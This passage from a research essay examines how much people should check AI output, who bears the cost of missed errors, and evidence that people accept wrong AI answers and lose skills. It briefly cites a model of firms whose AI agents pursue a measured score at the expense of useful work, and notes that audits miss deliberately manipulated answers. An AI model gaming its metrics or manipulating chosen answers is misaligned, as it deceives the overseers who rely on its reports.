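(1 − 0.0085)^n ≤ 0.05

which takes 352 clean drafts. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the threshold.

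A system with a true error rate of 0.5% is good enough to use unchecked, but it has only about a 17% chance of producing the required 352 clean drafts in a row. The audits also have to be more thorough than normal checks, because a 12-minute check in the worked example misses about one error in twelve. The result applies only to the kind of task the auditor sampled. A company that replaced its model partway through the audit would have to start again or argue that the new model is at least as good on that task.

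Even then, random audits would probably miss deliberate manipulation of a few chosen answers.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, over 540 short sessions, and notes that the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received one-page briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

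When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked every line about half the time, and at 10% and above it always checked every line.

As predicted, over-trust led the reviewer to miss errors. When Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate, 30%, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief on checking but lost 135 to errors. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure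 unverified but still checked nothing.

The AI reviewer's only problem was that it checked too little. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This is encouraging for AI reviewers, but a person may look straight at an error and still miss it, and this result doesn't show how often that happens.

The experiment did not properly test the claim that better AI systems make work faster but no more accurate. Nine lookups were enough to find every planted error, so no errors escaped when the reviewer checked fully, and there was no steady rate of missed errors to measure.

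### Where the model breaks

The exponential curve never reaches 100%, but some checks do. A bookkeeper who compares nine figures with nine sources is finished after the ninth. Other checks never get close. A reader who knows no contract law could study an invented precedent all day without suspecting it. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, had already objected that the exponential curve suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere. With two other curves that Lijo tried, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant. But over-trust never made the work slower or left fewer errors in it, and Lijo proves this for any detection curve.

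The model also assumes at most one error that matters in each draft. If there are several, the formulas still work with q replaced by the average number of errors per draft, provided the worker finds each error independently and each missed error adds a loss of c. They fail when errors are connected, for example when one wrong figure feeds into five others, or when the worker finds one error, fixes it, and then checks the rest less carefully.

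The biggest practical difficulty is that users rarely know the AI's error rate. Published averages don't help much, since error rates vary so much between tasks. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one survey respondent said, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Another thought that having to check defeated the purpose of using AI.

A user who is unsure of a system's error rate can still work out how much to check, because the expected loss depends only on the average of the rates they consider possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks a system is equally likely to be wrong 1% or 19% of the time should check as if the rate were 10%. A modest suspicion that a system is bad at a task therefore justifies a fair amount of checking.

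The other quantities are guesses too. *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* criticizes search theorists for multiplying formulas without saying how anyone would measure the inputs. The criticism applies here, since the 5 minutes and 600 minutes in the worked example are only illustrations. Lijo avoids part of the problem by asking how much time would have to be lost to an escaped error before a tool stopped being worthwhile. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if the time lost to each error is less than 600 minutes. The user still has to judge whether the loss is below that threshold, but does not need an exact figure.

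The model is therefore most useful for showing the direction of each effect. We should not rely much on the 12-minute figure, but the conclusions that quicker checks help and that too much trust does harm do not depend on the exact numbers.

### Who pays for the error

So far the worker has cared about all 600 minutes lost when an error goes uncaught. In practice, much of that loss falls on a client, a colleague or a member of the public.

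Suppose the worker bears only 60 of the 600 minutes. The worker's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the worker has no reason to check at all, even if they know the error rate. Skipping a 12-minute check saves the worker about 8 minutes a draft, but everyone else loses about 49.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies the same conflict between a worker and an employer. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In the paper's main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the worker and 26 points more to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

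If a worker is too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile, and doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort, the worker will hand it to the AI, because that saves the 2 points and loses the worker only 10% of 14, or 1.4. But the employer loses 2.6 points and gains only 0.6.

If the AI were right only 55% of the time, the same worker would lose 2.8 points by handing the task over, and so would do it by hand. Improving the AI from 55% to 65% accuracy therefore leaves the employer worse off. The worker also switches abruptly, from doing all the tasks to doing none, once handing them over becomes slightly more attractive than doing them by hand. This problem does not arise with workers who are good at checking, and the employer gains from giving them AI.

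An employer can pay workers directly for checking. Huang and colleagues find that rewards for visible checking lead more workers to check, while tight time limits push them towards handing work over or checking less. But careful checking is hard to make visible, because a worker could click through a checklist without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in their logs.

Firms may not always check too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents pursue a measured score at the expense of useful work, and whose owners can pay for verification to limit this. When all the firms verify more, they produce more and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. Without shared risks, owners in this model verify slightly too much. Shared risks change the result, because verification then also makes the common losses less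 likely. Society would also benefit if firms moved a little money from additional AI capacity into verification.

### Not enough reviewers

Checking limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on real professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review somebody else's attempt. Lijo points out that if an expert reviews every output, even an instant and perfect AI makes the work at most 3.7 times faster. OpenAI announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, but that figure left out review time. A firm that wants a speedup greater than 3.7 times has to spend less time on each review or review fewer outputs.

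In the model, spreading reviewers thinly lets many more errors through. If AI doubles the number of drafts in the worked example while the hours for review stay the same, each draft gets about 6 minutes of review instead of 12, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises from 0.85% to 2.9%. Because there are also twice as many drafts, the number that go out wrong rises almost sevenfold.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. The average active developer's pull requests more than doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and they also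 got larger.

The number of pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in review fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. AI reviewers made up for the drop in human review, increasing their coverage from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

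Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is fairly good evidence that quality did not collapse, since we would expect a collapse to affect these measures. Perhaps AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the people who silently approved changes had never caught much.

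The steady share of changes that were reversed is much weaker evidence that few errors escaped. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, so the figures leave out faults that nobody noticed. Faults may also take longer to find because fewer people read the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady share of a growing total also means more reversals, and the number per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets and was keen for the project to succeed.

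Other organisations are reviewing code less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on changes without AI, as they had on all changes in early 2024. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Changes from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

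Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that reviewers left more comments after agents were introduced. The studies count different things. If changes get bigger, comments per change can rise while comments per line fall.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the gap will widen in other kinds of work. It argues that as AI gets cheaper and expert checkers stay scarce, firms have a growing incentive to use unverified output, and hidden risks build up. The software evidence supports the first part of this argument. It is harder to tell whether risks are building up, because the measures we have would not detect them.

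Less review can still be the right decision. If a software company can undo a bad change in minutes, a missed error does little harm, so under the model the company should let many changes through unread. A hospital would be wrong to copy this practice for drug doses, even if its AI system had the same error rate.

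## How often people notice wrong AI output

Checking AI output only helps if the reader recognizes the errors. Researchers have measured how often people miss them by arranging for an AI system to give wrong answers and observing what people do with those answers. In most of these experiments, people accepted the wrong output more often than they rejected it. The experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways, some of which make people look more careless than they are, while others make them look more careful.

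### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some work. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

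In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult ChatGPT as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of about 14 (15 in the paper). The figures for people with the chatbot include the puzzles for which they never opened it, slightly under half of the total. When they did open it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time.

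The paper also reports that people followed wrong advice 73% of the time across all three experiments, including a group in the third that received money and feedback and followed it only 58% of the time. The 80% figure comes from the first experiment alone. Both figures count only cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the other 7%.

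The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves, and those working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Many people who "followed" the chatbot would presumably have given the same answer without it, so neither figure measures how often it changed somebody's mind. The 14-point loss is a better measure of the harm, and the 80% shows how rarely people noticed that anything was wrong.

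The chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one of the puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline cut accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the deadline (72%) as without it (75%). But those under the deadline replaced the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one only about 6% of the time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the deadline was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

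In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious.

This is encouraging, but people still did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. With money and feedback, they solved 64% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 46% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 19 points. Without money and feedback, the gap was 12 points. The comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the gap shrank. The experiment combined money with feedback, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback would be harder to provide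 outside a laboratory, since people usually ask a chatbot questions they don't know the answer to.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

People can also respond to a doubtful answer by admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

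The researchers wanted the AI advice to be wrong, so they chose details that seldom appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The study therefore shows what people do when the advice is bad, not how often chatbots are wrong about films or other subjects.

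In one of the experiments, participants without AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In one experiment that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose from 30 to 76.

The fall in accuracy is perhaps the most worrying of these results. People gave a third as many right answers, so some of them must have dropped an answer that was correct, or that they would have reached without help. If the AI had only influenced people who would otherwise have had no answer, there would have been more wrong answers but the same number of right ones.

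In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. These incentives made people ask for advice less often and somewhat improved their accuracy. But even with a reminder of the payments before every question, people with access to AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

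In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries now shown above search results. With money at stake, participants who saw it were right 14% of the time and declined to answer 7% of the time. They lost about 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than a cent for participants without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That is true in hindsight, but the participants did not know how bad this tool was. They did not see the model's name, and many had presumably found chatbots fairly reliable. Someone who expects an AI system to be right 80% of the time should take its answer rather than leave a question blank, even with 10 cents at stake. The participants failed to recognise from the answers themselves that these ones were unusually bad,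 which is hard to do because hallucinations read just like correct answers.

### Doctors

People who know a subject should notice more errors than people answering film trivia questions. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

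According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to address each error adequately, so roughly a quarter to a third caught it. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. With only 20 doctors and four faulty drafts, the exact rate is uncertain, but results this poor would be very unlikely if doctors usually caught such errors.

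Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, even though an omission leaves nothing false to look up. Perhaps a doctor who knows what a reply should contain notices when part of it is missing. Someone with no medical training could not do that.

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, the bad advice lowered scores on them by about 23 points. However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing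 good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

Similar results long predate language models. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. The paper also cites a 2023 mammogram study in which wrong advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

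Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that these results mix together. In the weak kind, people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, while in the strong kind they see it and follow the machine anyway. A doctor who sends a faulty AI draft may have skimmed it, or may have hesitated over a sentence and decided that the AI probably knew better. Putting the patient's record next to the draft would help a doctor who skimmed much more than one who deferred to the AI. Most experiments record only the final answer, so their results don't show which kind of bias occurred.

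Health professionals often leave AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The logs covered October 2023 to August 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other live trials also seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them first.

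Fewer errors may reach patients than Biro's simulation suggests, because a faulty draft does the patient no harm if the doctor ignores it. How many fewer depends on which drafts doctors ignore. If they discard the faulty ones, they are better at spotting errors than the simulation implies. If they discard drafts because of length or tone, the ones they keep may be just as likely to contain errors.

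### Experts who had already answered

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before they saw an AI judge's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

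The experts disagreed with the AI's score on 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers accepted as clear, and on 10% of the scores that were right. They caught larger errors more often, noticing 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores where they had seen a planted error and 17% where the AI was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it, but the experts had already recorded their own scores, so the right response to a wrong AI score was to leave theirs unchanged. The planted errors could have changed at most about a fifth of the experts' scores, whereas Biro's doctors let through two thirds of the faulty drafts.

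Scoring a video and editing a letter are too different to compare fairly. Still, it makes sense that people who have written down an answer are harder to mislead. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports that Shaw gives much the same advice to ordinary users who want to protect their critical thinking, which is to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it. This takes time, and much of the appeal of an AI draft is not having to write the first version.

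Experts can also miss errors that an AI system catches. One of the videos said that DNA is copied in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in the first round, and one said they did not know enough biology to judge. Someone who lacks the relevant knowledge will miss this kind of error whether a person or a machine made it.

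### What people say about checking

Most people know that AI systems make mistakes, and most say they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports a survey of 1,503 Americans that Google and the Ad Council, an American nonprofit, ran in May 2025. Of the respondents, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When asked an open question about whether they check the results, 890 people gave a usable answer. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 18% said they don't check.

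About a quarter of those who answered said they compare the output with other sources, usually through a search engine. This works well when the other sources are independent. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This saves a lot of effort but catches only errors that look wrong. Some respondents had stopped checking after a long run of good results.

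The 75% and the experimental results could easily both be true, because the survey did not measure how many errors people found. Someone who checks "sometimes" may not have checked the answer that was wrong, and people who do check can still miss errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did with drafts they were free to edit. The 75% may still be too high. Some people probably exaggerated, since few people like to admit to carelessness, and those who skipped the question may check less than those who answered it.

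### From the experiments to daily life

Shaw told Dolan that the puzzle experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The main worry is that the AI in the experiments was wrong far too often to represent ordinary use. The puzzle chatbot was wrong half the time, the film model nearly always, and Biro's drafts 22% of the time. In October 2026, 14% of chatbots' answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, and good systems do much better on easier tasks.

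Experiments in which the AI is often wrong exaggerate the harm of relying on it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people solved alone. With the same reliance, any chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised their scores, and one that was right 95% of the time would have raised them to about 69%. A person who follows such a chatbot without much thought will sometimes look foolish but will get more puzzles right than a person who ignores it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article on the research from Shaw and Nave's own university, accepts that such deference can be entirely rational where AI is more accurate.

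Not every system in use is that good. Fox and colleagues report a check of 565 clinical notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's consultation with a patient, which found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would have supplied, the figure is 25%. Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes on telephone consultations, where no examination took place. So Biro's error rate of 22% is not absurdly high for medical paperwork, although a failure in a note differs from an error in a letter to a patient.

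The low stakes in these studies probably make people look more careless than they are at work. Participants did not risk their jobs by getting the price of a ball wrong, and Biro's doctors knew that no patient would act on their replies. When Shaw and Nave added small payments and feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often. The prospect of a lawsuit very likely has some effect too. But much of the loss from a bad draft falls on people other than the one who checks it, so the checker's stakes may also be low in an office.

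The tasks were also unfamiliar, and participants had few ways to check the AI's answers. Hardly anyone remembers the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, but a bookkeeper who has had the same client for ten years may well notice an odd figure. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, which ruled out the web searches that many people say they rely on. Unfamiliar tasks and limited checking make people miss more errors in experiments than they would in work they know well. The experiments are a better guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness or contract.

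People can also trust machines too little. Jovchevski and colleagues mention research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms people. A short experiment leaves little time for this to develop, but someone who once went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot's mistake might double-check its answers for years. But people become more careful this way only if they find out about the mistake, and they never find out about many of the errors they miss.

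Other features of the experiments make people look more careful than they are. Participants usually know that somebody will judge their answers, and Dong and colleagues explicitly told their experts to verify the scores instead of copying them. An office worker who reads dozens of AI summaries a week has no such reminder. Errors are also much more common in experiments than in most daily use, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

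### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, "no tool" was nearly always the right answer, and the volunteers stopped searching each picture sooner.

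Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Time on the task also affects how much people notice. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. Within half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Bainbridge's limit for watching a quiet display comes from this finding.

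Haste may cause some of the effect in pictures. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that volunteers missed few rare targets if they could go back and correct their last answer, and a person reading an AI draft can usually do that. Haste less easily explains the missed cancers. None of these studies used AI text, so we don't know how large the effect is there, but it probably runs in the same direction. If doctors catch a third of errors when 22% of drafts are faulty, they may well catch a smaller share when 1% are.

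Fewer errors would still get through if the AI made them less often. Wolfe's volunteers missed a tool in 3.5% of all pictures when tools were common and in 0.3% when they were rare.

Readers' doubts are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose readers of an AI system's output do as well as Dong and colleagues' experts, who doubted 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 1% of the answers are wrong, out of 1,000 answers the readers will doubt about 4 wrong ones and 99 right ones. Since nearly all of these doubts are false alarms, readers may reasonably learn to ignore their doubts.

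Doubts are worth acting on if checking takes little effort. An answer that such a reader doubts has about a 4% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.6% for one that raises no doubt. In the earlier worked example, checking was worthwhile only when the chance of error was above 0.85%, so the reader should check the doubtful answers and accept the others. Doubt alone is a poor reason to reject an answer, since about 96% of the doubted answers are right.

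## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

The argument's third premise is that relying on AI reduces the skill people need to notice errors. To test this, we need to know whether using AI makes people worse at the work when they do it alone. Showing that people miss many errors today is not enough, because they might have missed the same errors before they used AI.

People may do badly without AI for three reasons. They may have forgotten how to do the work (deskilling), they may never have learned (never-skilling), or they may know how but not try very hard when they first have to work without it. This last problem is a drop in effort rather than a loss of skill, and it may pass within a week.

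A single test without AI can't distinguish between deskilling, never-skilling and a drop in effort. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes testing people without AI before and after a period of AI use, and including a delayed test and unfamiliar problems. After deskilling, people would score below their own earlier results, and would still do so weeks later. Detecting never-skilling requires a comparison group that doesn't use AI, because learners who use AI may improve, but by less than they would have without it. A drop in effort should fade with time, and shrink if the researchers pay for correct answers.

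Hardly any study does all of this. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but as Fan points out, the records show what people produce with AI and not what they could do without it, which can be very different. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI systematically overstated how well they did afterwards on their own. A manager who judges junior staff by their AI-assisted work could easily overestimate what they can do alone.

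### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on effort, from three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, which anyone could skip. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

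This experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could pass that test by asking it for the answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everybody before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% of answers right and the comparison group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the comparison group 7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The differences were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where the AI group got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the comparison group got 89% right and skipped 1%.

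In each experiment, people who had used the AI skipped more problems than the comparison group, but this difference was only about half the size of the gap in right answers, so giving up explains at most about half of the gap. The rest came from wrong answers. Some of those may reflect carelessness, and some may reflect missed practice, since the comparison group had just done a dozen similar problems unaided. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had mainly asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

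A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget fractions, so deskilling does not explain this result. The participants also had little reason to try, because they earned the same fee whatever they answered. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that the effect could build up over months of use. This is plausible, but they tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

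### Learning with AI at hand

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a trial of software engineers, gives clearer evidence of never-skilling. The 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

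The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so any bias from its commercial interests would presumably have favoured a more flattering result.

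The quiz tested whether people understood the concepts, could read code, and could debug it, meaning find what is wrong with it and why. The gap was largest on debugging, and that result matters more than the overall score for whether people can catch AI's mistakes. A programmer who lets AI write the code can get by without remembering how to write it, but still has to recognise when it is wrong. If learning with AI weakens debugging most, programmers who rely on AI for new tools will be worst at the part of the job they still have to do themselves.

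A simple explanation for the gap is that people seem to learn to diagnose faults through practice, and participants with AI got less of it. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while coding and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical participant with AI.

The debugging result needs some caution, though. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and it splits a 14-question quiz into three parts, with only 26 people in each group. They also paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, which is not how a careful employee would learn a tool they expected to use for years. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

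How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Seven people asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%. Four had it write everything and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they averaged 24% and took the longest. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, but the last group's result is worrying because asking the AI whether the code is right is an obvious thing for an unsure user to do.

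Studies of students have found similar effects. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those given a plain chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice performance by 127% with no detectable harm on the exam. In another trial, by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. A drop in effort would be unlikely to last that long, so those students had probably learned less.

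AI sometimes helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added about another quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. According to Fan's account, students who had asked the AI for explanations gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which complicates the results.

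Over longer periods we have only observational evidence. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in people's practice records were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two leading student contests. The contests forbid AI, so they may select for people who used it to learn rather than to avoid learning. Strong programmers might also have improved anyway.

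On this evidence, never-skilling is real but avoidable. It happens mainly when people take answers from the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI users reported using it mainly that way, though all they gained was a little time.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Much of the checking of AI's work now falls to people who already know their job. The most discussed evidence that such people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can help doctors find adenomas by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

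Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

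Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The fall is probably not due to chance, but it could be small, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and they carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But the records did not give the reason for the examination in 37% of cases,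 and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

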